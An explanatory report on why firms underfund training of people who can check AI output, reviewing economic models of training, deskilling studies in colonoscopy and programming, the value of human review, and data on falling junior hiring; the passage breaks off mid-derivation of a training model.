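# Policies to Preserve the Human Expertise Needed to Check AI

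## Why firms underfund the skill of checking AI

Most people who can find mistakes in contracts, computer programs or accounts learned to do so in their first few years at work, on tasks that senior staff didn't want. AI systems now do many of those tasks faster and for less money. Employers still need people who can tell when a system has got something wrong, but each employer can save money by training fewer beginners and hiring experienced people trained elsewhere. If enough employers do this, there may be fewer experienced people for any of them to hire. Governments and professions have responded to similar shortages with levies, apprenticeships, licences and publicly funded training posts, though rarely with AI in mind.

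Law firms' clients used to pay for the work that taught junior lawyers, over several years, to spot a bad lease. In Slaw's *The Hidden Economics of the Vanishing Apprenticeship* (2026), a column on Canadian law firms, Paul Saunders of the firm Stewart McKelvey recalls learning contract law by reading leases line by line for due diligence, the examination of a company's obligations before a deal. A junior with an AI tool can now summarize the same leases in minutes. The economist Luis Garicano, in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, puts the price of a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour, which more than covered the associate's salary. Junior work has always served both billing and training, the law professor Nik Guggenberger says in Axios' *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline* (2026). *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) describes the same arrangement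 in software, where junior programmers become the people who maintain and design large systems.

Drudge work was not a very good way to train junior lawyers. In the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *The training crisis* (2026), Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins point out that nobody has shown that exhausted associates learn efficiently by reading documents at 3 a.m. But according to a column in Slaw, the volume of work let juniors make hundreds of mistakes that no client ever saw before anyone relied on their judgment. The same column reports that American legal employment was at a ten-year high in early 2026, with firms recruiting students two and a half years ahead. It raises the concern that the same number of juniors now do less of the work that used to teach them, a change that would not show up in headcounts.

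The legal profession's rules rely on someone being able to check AI output. The Law Society of Ontario tells lawyers that a human must independently verify what an AI tool produces. This may get harder as the tools improve, because the remaining errors are less obvious. Roberts and Wilkins contrast an invented citation, which is easy to catch, with a plausible contract clause that is slightly wrong.

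### What kind of good is checking skill?

Checking skill is the ability to detect errors in a given kind of work without help from AI. The expertise commons is the pool of people in an occupation who have this skill. All of the occupation's employers, clients and regulators draw on that pool.

The way economists classify goods helps explain why such a pool might run short. They ask whether people can be kept from using a good and whether one person's use leaves less for others. The political economist Elinor Ostrom treats both as matters of degree. In *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), she describes a public good as one that is hard to exclude people from and that one person's use does not diminish, such as national defence or a weather forecast. A common-pool resource, such as a fishery or groundwater, is just as hard to exclude people from, but one person's use leaves less for others.

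The expertise commons has features of both a common-pool resource and a public good. Experts available for hire resemble a common-pool resource: any hospital can recruit from the pool of experienced radiologists, but a radiologist who joins one hospital is no longer available to the others. The wider safety that comes from having independent checkers is a public good. Regulators can staff inspections, courts can find expert witnesses, and a company in trouble can call in someone who understands what went wrong. A bank that never trained an analyst benefits from this safety as much as one that trained hundreds, and neither leaves less of it for others.

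The skill of checking AI is only partly a public good, even though Ostrom's table lists knowledge as one. Unlike written knowledge, this skill resides in people, and a radiologist can read only one scan at a time.

The two benefits also differ in who pays for them. Employers compete for experts, so they pay for an expert's hours, but nobody pays for the general safety. There could therefore be too few experts even if the labour market priced every expert's services correctly.

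### Becker's theory and the poaching problem

The standard account of who pays for training is Becker's *Investment in Human Capital* (1962). General training teaches skills that are as useful to other employers as to the one providing it. Becker's examples are a machinist trained in the army, whose skills are valuable to steel and aircraft firms, and a doctor who interned at one hospital and can work at any other. In a competitive labour market, rival employers bid up the trained worker's wage by exactly as much as the training raised the worker's output. The firm that provided the training must match that wage or lose the worker, so it earns no return either way. Hiring workers trained at another employer's expense is called poaching.

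Becker did not conclude that general training never happens. Trainees can pay for it themselves by accepting low wages, and it is worth their while because their later wages rise. If all the training takes place in the first period, the trainee's wage is

W₀ = MP₀ − k

where MP₀ is the value of what the trainee actually produces in that period and k is what the firm spends on teaching. A trainee who produces 50 and costs 30 to teach earns 20. Economists sometimes forget this step, as Bet On It's *A Question Almost All My Labor Students Got Right* complains: a firm can offer a below-market wage during training, or even no wage, and so has no reason to refuse to train.

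AI weakens this solution. Suppose an AI system can do the trainee's work so cheaply that the work's market value drops from 50 to 10. The formula now gives a wage of −20, so the trainee would have to pay to work. Law students already pay tuition, and Becker allowed that a trainee's earnings might be negative, but many beginners cannot borrow against a future salary, and minimum-wage laws rule out many of the remaining arrangements. Garicano calls the result the "AI-Becker problem". Firms always risked losing trained experts to rivals, but they accepted the risk because beginners brought in money while they trained. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe the same change as a move from earning while learning to paying to practise.

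Becker's perfectly competitive market is an extreme case. Employers do pay for general training when labour markets are imperfect, as *Beyond Becker* (Acemoglu and Pischke, 1999) shows in a survey of theories of such training. German firms, for example, train apprentices despite poaching. Some of what senior staff know is also of little use elsewhere, such as judgment about a particular firm's institutional history and how it handles its clients (Brookings, *Borrowed expertise*, 2026). So a firm that trains usually keeps part of the return, and whether it trains depends on how large that part is relative to the cost.

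Suppose training one person to check AI costs 100 and yields benefits worth 150 across the industry. The firm that trains them keeps only 60, because the rest goes to the trainee in higher pay, to later employers and to clients. The firm would therefore lose 40 on each person it trains, even though the industry would gain 50. Unless trainees can cover that loss, no firm trains anyone, and every firm ends up worse off than if they all trained people.

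If the trainee does billable work worth 50 during training, the net cost falls to 50. The firm still keeps 60, so it makes a profit of 10 and has reason to train even if it ignores the benefit to the profession. Without the billable work, the firm loses 40 again. Poaching is no worse than before, but the firm no longer has the income that outweighed it.

### Lovett's "Cognitive Commons"

*The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (2026), by Nolan Lovett of NATO Special Operations University, gives the fullest account of the problem as one of shared supply. Lovett uses "Cognitive Commons" to mean a profession's collective pool of deep human expertise. This is slightly broader than the expertise commons because it includes handling novel situations as well as checking. Lovett argues that nobody ever governed this pool. Firms hired juniors to do junior work, and this produced the next generation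 of experts as a side effect, which Lovett calls "accidental alignment".

The damage is slow to appear. Employers took on today's experienced workers 5 to 20 years ago. If firms began cutting junior posts in 2023, the current supply of seniors still reflects training from 2003 to 2020, and Lovett estimates that the shortage would appear between 2030 and 2045. Until then, an employer looking for a senior engineer finds plenty of candidates and concludes that nothing is wrong.

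Firms can reduce the supply of people able to check AI in two ways. They may remove junior jobs, or they may keep those jobs but have AI do the part that involved struggling with the problem. Employment statistics can show only the first. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) adds that as fewer people are able to evaluate work, each check costs more, so checking may stop being worthwhile even in fields where people now do it reliably.

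Much of the argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of checking. Surface validation means looking for obvious errors, incoherence and bad formatting, which people can learn to do by using AI. Substantive validation means recognizing that a plausible answer is wrong for reasons particular to the field. For example, a programmer can confirm that code runs with a surface check, but needs substantive validation to see that it will be very hard to maintain. Lovett argues that only substantive validation requires deep knowledge of the field, and that this knowledge comes from years of effortful practice. An organization that has lost this knowledge may not notice, because its work still passes the surface checks.

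One piece of evidence for the distinction between surface and substantive validation fits less well than Lovett suggests. In an experiment by Vicente and Matute, 80.7% of participants detected errors in an AI system's recommendations, yet they continued to follow bad advice. Lovett interprets this as surface validation working and substantive validation failing, but participants could equally have recognized the mistakes and followed the AI's advice out of deference. Lovett accepts that being willing to question the system is a separate requirement from knowledge. If so, more training in the subject alone would not produce people who overrule AI when they should.

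#### When the argument applies

Lovett sets three conditions, all of which must hold:

1. AI performs the tasks on which beginners used to develop their expertise. Nursing and the building trades, where people learn largely through physical practice, are less exposed.
2. That experience is hard to reproduce outside the workplace.
3. Employers depend on a shared pool of experts, cannot keep one another out of it, and can damage its renewal by cutting junior posts.

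The second condition is the most open to dispute, because AI itself might supply the missing practice through simulated negotiations or patient tutoring. Brookings grants that this is already happening in places, but observes that the tools most students use simply give them the answer. Roberts and Wilkins doubt that practice without consequences teaches the same lessons, and note that airlines, which have used simulators for years, still make pilots serve as co-pilots first. Simulation may well shorten an apprenticeship, but nobody has yet shown that it can replace one.

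Expertise can also develop without an employer planning for it. *Health workforce development in the Age of Intelligence* (2026), a response to Lovett from global health, describes a district immunization officer who attended a two-day workshop and then spent a decade working out alone why children in three settlements kept missing their vaccinations. Her case is evidence against the idea that experts need a formal pipeline, but it is weaker evidence that they can do without the work, since she learned by trying to solve the problem.

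Where the conditions hold, five factors determine how vulnerable an occupation is:

| Factor | An occupation is more vulnerable when |
|---|---|
| Task substitutability | AI can do the particular tasks on which beginners learned |
| Regulatory intensity | few rules demand documented human expertise or supervised practice |
| Safety criticality | failures of expertise cause no immediate, visible catastrophe |
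| Strength of professional associations | no association can enforce standards of training |
| Work modularization | the job splits into separate pieces that AI can take over one at a time |

By these criteria, Lovett places software engineering, financial analysis and legal research among the more vulnerable occupations, and expects slower erosion in medicine and engineering. Lovett also lists law among the professions with strict rules on human expertise and supervised practice. The two claims are compatible because a licence may protect the title of lawyer without preventing firms from using AI for junior lawyers' research.

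*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) provides some support for the first factor. In this survey experiment, managers rated how willing they were to use AI instead of hiring another entry-level employee. Their willingness was 0.54 points lower on a five-point scale for complex tasks than for standardized ones. These are stated intentions, which may not match what the managers later do, but they suggest that AI will replace the simplest junior work first, which is usually where beginners start.

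#### What is established and what is predicted

Lovett presents as established that employment of young workers has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, that doing a task well with AI does not reliably carry over to doing it well without AI, and that many workers skip checking altogether. Lovett derives two further claims from theory, with indirect support: that these trends amount to a commons problem, and that directing AI well depends on knowing the field. The rest is prediction, including the claim that each new cohort will be worse at substantive validation, the ranking of occupations by the five factors, and the hope that governance can slow the decline. Lovett also says that most professions show no measurable disruption to hiring so far.

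Even the hiring evidence needs careful interpretation, because a fall in junior jobs is easier to measure than to explain. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists other possible causes in software, including interest rates, tax code changes and a correction after the hiring spree that followed 2021. Nobody has yet observed a profession running out of competent checkers. The case for acting now therefore rests on the mechanism that leads firms to underfund this skill, and on the long delay before a shortage would become visible.

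### How far the comparison with a commons goes

Expertise is lost when people retire and nobody has trained their replacements. Lovett's definition likewise places the harm in the "regeneration mechanism". This differs from Garrett Hardin's original tragedy of the commons, in which herders ruin a pasture by grazing too many animals on it, because expertise does not wear out with use. A senior auditor who checks a set of accounts is no worse at auditing afterwards, and is probably slightly better.

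This difference affects the choice of remedy. Limiting catches lets a fishery recover, but limiting how often firms consult their experts would achieve nothing, and might do harm if the experts got less practice. The expertise commons needs a steady inflow of new people, and somebody has to pay for it. In that respect, the problem looks more like funding a public good than preventing overfishing. Experts' time is still scarce, though. A senior lawyer who spends an hour checking AI output can't use that hour to correct a junior's draft, so heavy demand for checking today could slow the training of new experts.

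The argument also assumes that AI will continue to need human checks. If AI became fully reliable on its own, Lovett says, the problem would instead be displaced workers. This could happen task by task, and training human checkers for some tasks would then be a waste. Brookings estimates that the juniors a firm does not hire today are the seniors it will lack in 15 years, so a profession choosing the size of this year's intake is effectively guessing how reliable AI will be around 2040. Training too many people wastes money, but a profession that trains too few cannot fix the shortage quickly, however much it spends. That is a reason to keep some checking skill as insurance, though it doesn't determine how much.

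Using a second AI system to check the first would be far cheaper than training people. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to do this as computing costs fall, but warn that two systems with the same architecture and training miss the same errors, so the checker tends to accept mistakes it should catch. They assume this effect in their model, as a penalty much greater than one, and do not measure it. The size of the problem in practice must depend on how different the two systems are. Someone also has to find out whether the pair can be trusted in a given field, and where real-world results are slow to arrive or hard to interpret, that takes people who can judge the work themselves.

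### Three things a policy might do

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, concludes that sustaining oversight takes deliberate investment in training and in maintaining people's capabilities over the long term. A policy could help by paying for training, guaranteeing demand for skilled people, or requiring proof of skill. Existing schemes can be judged on these three functions, whatever their original purpose.

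Subsidizing training directly reduces the firm's loss. In the example above, a subsidy of slightly more than 40 would make training worthwhile. The money might come from taxes or from a training levy, a compulsory charge on employers that funds training or is reduced when they train. But where juniors still bring in 50 through their own work, the firm would have trained them anyway, so the subsidy produces no additional training and is what economists call deadweight spending.

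A government can guarantee demand for the skill by requiring a qualified person to do or approve certain work. Occupational licensing does this by legally barring people from certain work unless they have an approved qualification. This gives people a reason to acquire the skill, but it does not stop poaching. If a new rule raised the value of a trained reviewer from 150 to 200 but the firm that trained them still kept only 60, the firm would still refuse to train. By contrast, a rule that reserved some work for trainees would restore part of the income that once covered their training.

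Proof of skill matters because surface and substantive validation can look the same from outside. A government that funds courses or requires a signature may get certified people who still miss errors. It could instead test unaided performance or impose a practice floor, which requires a person to do a minimum amount of a task in a set period to stay qualified for it. The right level is harder to determine. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) finds that earlier accounts do not establish how much checking capacity an organization needs when an automated check fails, how long that capacity lasts without use, or how long it takes to rebuild.

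## What using AI does to people's unaided skill

AI could shrink the expertise commons even if firms kept hiring as many juniors as before. Experienced people might lose skills they no longer use, and beginners who work with AI from the start might never learn those skills. Researchers have tested both possibilities by taking the AI away and seeing how well people do.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

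The best-known evidence that experts get worse comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) followed 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to help spot growths. Each doctor had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres were in a trial that switched the AI on or off by date, so the doctors still did some procedures without it.

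Budzyń and colleagues compared these unaided procedures with ones from the three months before the AI arrived. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. On days when the AI was on, the rate was 25.3%, which is also lower than before the AI arrived, although that difference could be due to chance. Anyone who looked only at the months after the AI arrived would have seen a higher rate with it than without it, and concluded that it was helping.

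The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in a reaction published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the extra workload might explain the result. Busy doctors may withdraw the camera faster and miss more adenomas even if their skill hasn't declined, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on withdrawal times. The later patients were also three years younger at the median, which makes an adenoma less likely, but more of them were men, which makes one more likely. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of detection were still 31% lower.

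The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. Centres that started with the highest rates fell furthest, and some of that may be a drift back towards the average. Critics cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* add that the doctors found about as many advanced adenomas as before, which would be surprising if they had really lost skill. This objection is weaker than it looks, because they found only about six advanced adenomas per 100 procedures and the confidence interval allows for a change of roughly half in either direction.

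Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have been paying less attention rather than forgetting what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect the doctors became less motivated and focused. A lapse in attention might end soon after the AI is removed, but lost skill would require retraining.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication, and its results fit the milder explanation. In the study, 13 Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The outcome was how often they found a polyp at least 5 mm across, which can be measured without laboratory analysis. Experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of procedures before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. AI helped the less experienced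 doctors while they used it, raising their rate from 31.9% to 39.5%. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, but after adjustment for differences between patients, this was not measurably different from their rate before AI.

Pedersen and colleagues note that they tested doctors after removing the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Any deskilling may therefore wear off. But their result doesn't rule out a lasting loss. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, and three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 procedures or fewer in the final phase.

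Other evidence from colonoscopy is more reassuring but no stronger. Pedersen and colleagues describe a study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection held steady for three years after AI was introduced, although doctors would normally gain experience in that time. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who learned with AI later did better than those who learned conventionally, but the study included only six endoscopists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of deskilling, the Polish one.

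### Learning with an AI assistant

The evidence on learners is better because researchers can randomly assign who gets AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half had access to a chat assistant that could write the whole solution, and the rest worked from the instructions and examples. All 52 then took a quiz, without AI, on reading code, finding bugs and explaining how the library works.

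The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. (The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) The gap was widest on the debugging questions, which are the closest to checking an AI system's code. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more about debugging because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. It didn't save more time partly because some people spent so long writing questions to the assistant.

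Scores within the AI group depended heavily on how people used it:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
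| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it find or fix bugs | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The seven people who asked the AI only about concepts did about as well as the programmers without AI. But participants chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious, or better programmers to begin with. The groups were also tiny. The quiz came straight after the task, and a gap measured after one hour with a new library may close within a week of using it.

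In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter did so despite explicit warnings. They eventually moved the study to another platform and checked screen recordings. Any policy that tests unaided performance will need supervision at least that strict.

Using AI can also make people give up sooner. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a reading-comprehension experiment with 168 participants in which people who had been using AI solved 76% of the problems after losing access to it, compared with 89% for people who never had it. Those who lost access also skipped more problems. Giving up early is a serious weakness in a checker because many errors are found only through long, tedious review.

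### When AI preserves or improves learning

A tool that gives hints can have different effects from one that gives answers. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in high-school mathematics. Students with an ordinary ChatGPT interface got 48% better grades on practice problems, but 17% worse grades on an exam without AI. Students with an AI tutor that gave hints also got better practice grades, and they did no worse on the exam.

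Making people try first also seems to improve the quality of their work. In a study of advertising that Yao also reviews, experts wrote worse ads when an AI system drafted the copy for them, and non-experts wrote better ads when the AI commented on their own drafts.

The longest of these experiments on professionals involved 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms. Autor and colleagues gave a random group of them AI drafting tools for three months, then gave all the lawyers a task to do without AI. Those who had used the tools beat the others by 0.32 standard deviations, according to The Signal, a newsletter on AI. That would move an average lawyer to about the 63rd percentile. Senior lawyers gained 0.45 standard deviations. Juniors did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly. Autor and colleagues take this to mean that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced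 it for others.

This is strong evidence that using AI doesn't always erode unaided skill, but it does little to reduce concern about beginners. The AI group was also trained to use the tools, so the result may not apply to firms that provide licences without training. According to the trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, Google's "product user acquisition goals" were one reason for making the AI group twice as large as the control group.

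A trial with law students had a more encouraging result. Midwest Frontier AI reports that four University of Minnesota professors ran it with about 100 upper-year students, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Students who used AI to pull together legal materials did better when they later had to apply the law and nobody had AI. The professors had expected them to understand the law less well. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the four, explains why the result surprised them in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* In the last stage, everyone used AI to revise a memo. Weak memos improved and strong ones got worse. Noisy marking would produce some of that pattern by itself, but the pattern resembles what happened to the expert ad writers.

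Older tools also give some reason for optimism. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. Call-centre workers who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster during outages than before they got it. Chess players who trained with computers gained about 11 rating points a year, mostly at the lower levels. Yao attributes the chess gains to the computer replacing the opponent, which means the player still has to think. The main reason to doubt that the older results apply to generative AI is that it can do the thinking as well.

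#### Competitive programmers

Yao's own study covers a much longer period than the experiments. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not see who used AI, so looked for signs of its use: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick retries after a failure. Some of these users also reached the finals of international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person.

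Among users who had not reached those finals, those with a one standard deviation stronger AI-like pattern gained 18 fewer rating points on average, a difference of about 6% of the average gain. There was no clear relationship among the finalists. In the university contest, finalists who started competitive programming after AI coding tools appeared tended to be on higher-scoring teams if their practice had become more AI-like.

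Yao thinks the qualifying rounds screen out people who let AI do their practice for them and admit those who use it to practise better. If so, a supervised test can distinguish people whose practice records look the same. The evidence is suggestive at best. People who joined before either GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT came out practised much the same way at the same stage of their careers, so the "AI-like" pattern may partly reflect something else. The positive result in the university contest is based on 67 people and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. With a looser definition of an active user, the finalists' ratings suffered too.

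The data also can't show whether the prospect of sitting such a test would make people practise properly, or whether the test would merely pick out those who would have done so anyway. It would add to the expertise commons only if it changed how people practise.

### Does a human check still help?

Preserving people's ability to check AI is worth the money only if they catch errors that would otherwise get through. Once an AI system is better at a task than its reviewer, the reviewer may do more harm than good by replacing right answers with wrong ones.

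Research on teams of people and AI gives this objection some support. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cautions that most of these experiments used simpler systems than today's language models and that the results varied widely.

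A little arithmetic shows why review gets harder to justify as AI improves. Suppose the AI gets a share e of cases wrong. A reviewer corrects a share d of those errors, but also spoils a share f of the answers that were right. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

e × d > (1 − e) × f

If the AI is wrong in 20% of cases and the reviewer corrects half of its errors, review reduces total errors as long as the reviewer spoils fewer than 12.5% of the right answers. If the AI is wrong in only 2% of cases, the limit drops to about 1%, because an equally skilled reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. One way to limit the damage is to let reviewers send doubtful cases for a second look but not overrule the AI on their own.

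Reviewers may also catch fewer errors when they work alongside AI. In one study in Yao's review, even experienced radiologists made more wrong diagnoses with wrong AI advice than with no advice. In another, recruiters with a high-quality AI tool stopped paying attention and deferred to it. In experiments that Shaw and Nave published in 2026, people accepted AI suggestions with little scrutiny and became more confident even after the AI had made mistakes. So d depends on how people work as well as what they know.

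A human check also adds more when software can't verify the work. In a formal mathematical proof, a program such as Lean checks every step, and a person who rereads the steps will almost never find an error that the program missed. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended. Software verifies computer code less reliably, because automatic tests catch only the faults that someone thought to test for. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites one estimate that weak tests and leaked solutions inflated AI systems' scores on a well-known coding benchmark severalfold. No program can certify that a contract clause suits a client, or that a diagnosis fits everything a patient has said, and the consequences of a mistake may take years to appear. The case for supporting people's checking skill is strongest in this kind of work.

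Human review is most likely to improve detection when the reviewer knows something the AI doesn't, as a family doctor may when they remember how a patient looked last month. But people easily lose this advantage. In research by Fügener and colleagues that Yao reviews, AI advice made each person more accurate but also made everyone's answers more alike. People gave up some of what they knew that the AI did not, and groups working with AI were far less effective than groups without it. This suggests that reviewers should record their own judgment before they see the AI's.

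People are also useful as a reserve for when an automated check fails. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* models an organization that uses both people and an automated checker. As the checker improves, human skill reduces errors by less while the checker is working, so the organization invests less in keeping people in practice. In the paper's illustration, an organization with a very good checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but only 21.5% when it first fails. An organization with a weaker checker would still detect 75% when its checker first fails. These figures come from assumptions, not observation, but they show how a better tool could lead an organization to miss more errors when the tool fails.

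### From individuals to whole occupations

None of these studies measures checking skill across an occupation. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) explains that AI companies' records cover huge numbers of people but show what they do with AI, not what they could do without it. Experiments do measure unaided performance, but in small groups and over periods from an hour to a few months. Yao's data span eight years, but competitive programming is not an occupation, and competitors are not paid to find mistakes in other people's code.

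Results for individuals don't simply scale up to a whole occupation, because an occupation's checking skill also depends on how many people enter it, who leaves, and what work the remaining experts do. If AI helps senior lawyers and stalls half of the juniors, as the patent experiment hints, average skill might rise for a decade before falling.

Fan proposes linking consenting people's AI usage records to their results on later tests without AI, while randomly varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints or feedback. Such a study could show within a few years which kinds of help build skill. It would take much longer to follow a group of juniors until everyone else relied on them to catch mistakes.

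## Who pays to train juniors when AI does junior work

US payroll records show that employers are taking on fewer juniors in the occupations where AI can do the most, but nobody will know for years how well today's juniors can check AI's work. Economists disagree about how much of the fall in hiring AI caused. Several of them have also modelled how training changes when AI can do a beginner's job. They agree that AI can reduce the value of the work juniors used to do in return for training, but disagree about why nobody else pays for that training, and so they recommend different remedies.

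### The evidence on junior hiring

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen analysed records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ over 26 million Americans. They followed the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers, and sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed occupations had grown as fast as the others, they would have 110 young workers for every 100 they started with, instead of 89, a shortfall of 19%.

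Employment of older workers, aged 35 to 49, grew by about 10% in the two most exposed groups of occupations, and there was no sign of widespread job losses. Firms hired fewer young people but didn't dismiss more of them.

The first version of the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a relative fall of 13%, and in November 2025 they reported 16%. Both figures came from regressions that allowed for shocks to individual firms. By a simpler measure, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Because the methods differ, 13%, 16% and 19% do not form a trend. In a summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that their estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they set up the calculation.

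Education is the biggest problem for the AI explanation. Before adjustment, young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points behind those in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the gap to 9 points. In a second sample, of firms present since 2021, the same adjustment cut it from 19 points to 6, a gap that could be due to chance. Employers may have become less willing to hire young graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may be especially good at the written knowledge that degrees teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. A similar gap appears in jobs that don't require a degree, which is some evidence against the first explanation.

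The ADP firms are also larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Some of the divergence began during the pandemic, before ChatGPT, although the exposed occupations had returned to roughly their earlier relative position by November 2022.

#### Rival explanations

Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the result, and the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. Some economists blamed the gap on interest rates because they rose sharply in 2022, just before it opened.

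Remote work is a more serious rival explanation. Lambert and Schindler (2026) point out in *The Broken Ladder* that the jobs most exposed to AI also tend to be ones people can do from home. Their data cover 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. According to *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, accounting for remote work considerably weakens AI's apparent effect in some settings. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to the ADP data, the gap narrowed only from 18 points to 15.

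If remote work caused part of the fall, the training would still be lost. Emanuel and colleagues found that young engineers at one large American company got more feedback, and later wrote better code, when they sat near experienced coworkers. Firms may hire fewer juniors because teaching them from a distance is hard, and a tax on AI would not make it easier.

The best-known null result comes from Denmark. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) cites Humlum and Vestergaard's finding that chatbots spread widely and changed how people organized their tasks but had little measurable effect on earnings. This conflicts with the US study less than it seems to, because the US adjustment came through employment, not base pay. Other results are harder to reconcile with it. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* cites research by Fairlie and Wu and by the OECD that found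 no distinct drop in junior hiring after language models arrived, or no rise in unemployment. It also describes a study in which job adverts fell in exposed occupations, but not significantly faster for junior posts than for senior ones.

Two findings make it likely that AI explains at least some of the US fall. Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people use the AI system Claude to do tasks for them, and held up where they mainly use it to help them do the work themselves. Neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce that pattern. Hosseini and Lichtinger, whom Ide also cites, found that junior employment at firms that adopted generative AI fell by 9% relative to firms that didn't, while senior employment held steady. But firms that adopt AI may differ from the rest in other ways, so even this comparison doesn't show how much of the fall AI caused.

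### How juniors pay for training with work

Junior lawyers and interns have usually paid for their training by producing more than they earn. Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, model what happens to this bargain when AI can do the menial work. They assume that trainees have no money to pay for training and cannot credibly promise to pay later, so the senior teaches slowly and keeps part of what the trainee produces in the meantime.

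In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo describes AI's effect on this arrangement as a race between a floor and a ceiling. AI raises the floor because a trainee who knows less than the AI has nothing to offer, so trainees have less low-level work to exchange for training. It may also raise the ceiling by making fully trained people more productive, which gives the senior more to teach and the trainee more reason to stay.

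Garicano and Rayo sum up the race in an "expertise leverage ratio". In the latest version, this is the output of a fully trained graduate divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. An earlier version divided the graduate's output by what AI produces on its own, and Rayo still explains it that way in Kellogg Insight. If the ratio is above *e*, about 2.72, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI.

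A stripped-down version of the argument shows where *e* comes from. Suppose an expert produces X a year, everyone discounts the future at a rate r a year, and trainees hand over everything they produce until training ends. A trainee with s years to go can leave now and produce x a year for good, or stay and produce X a year once training is over. The trainee stays only if

x ≤ X × e^(−rs)

The senior teaches just fast enough to keep the trainee at that limit, because teaching any faster would let the trainee leave early. At the start of a training period of T years, all the work the senior will receive is worth

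T × X × e^(−rT)

A longer period brings in more years of work, but the trainee has to begin at a lower level. The two effects balance at T = 1/r, when the trainee begins at X/e, about 37% of an expert's output.

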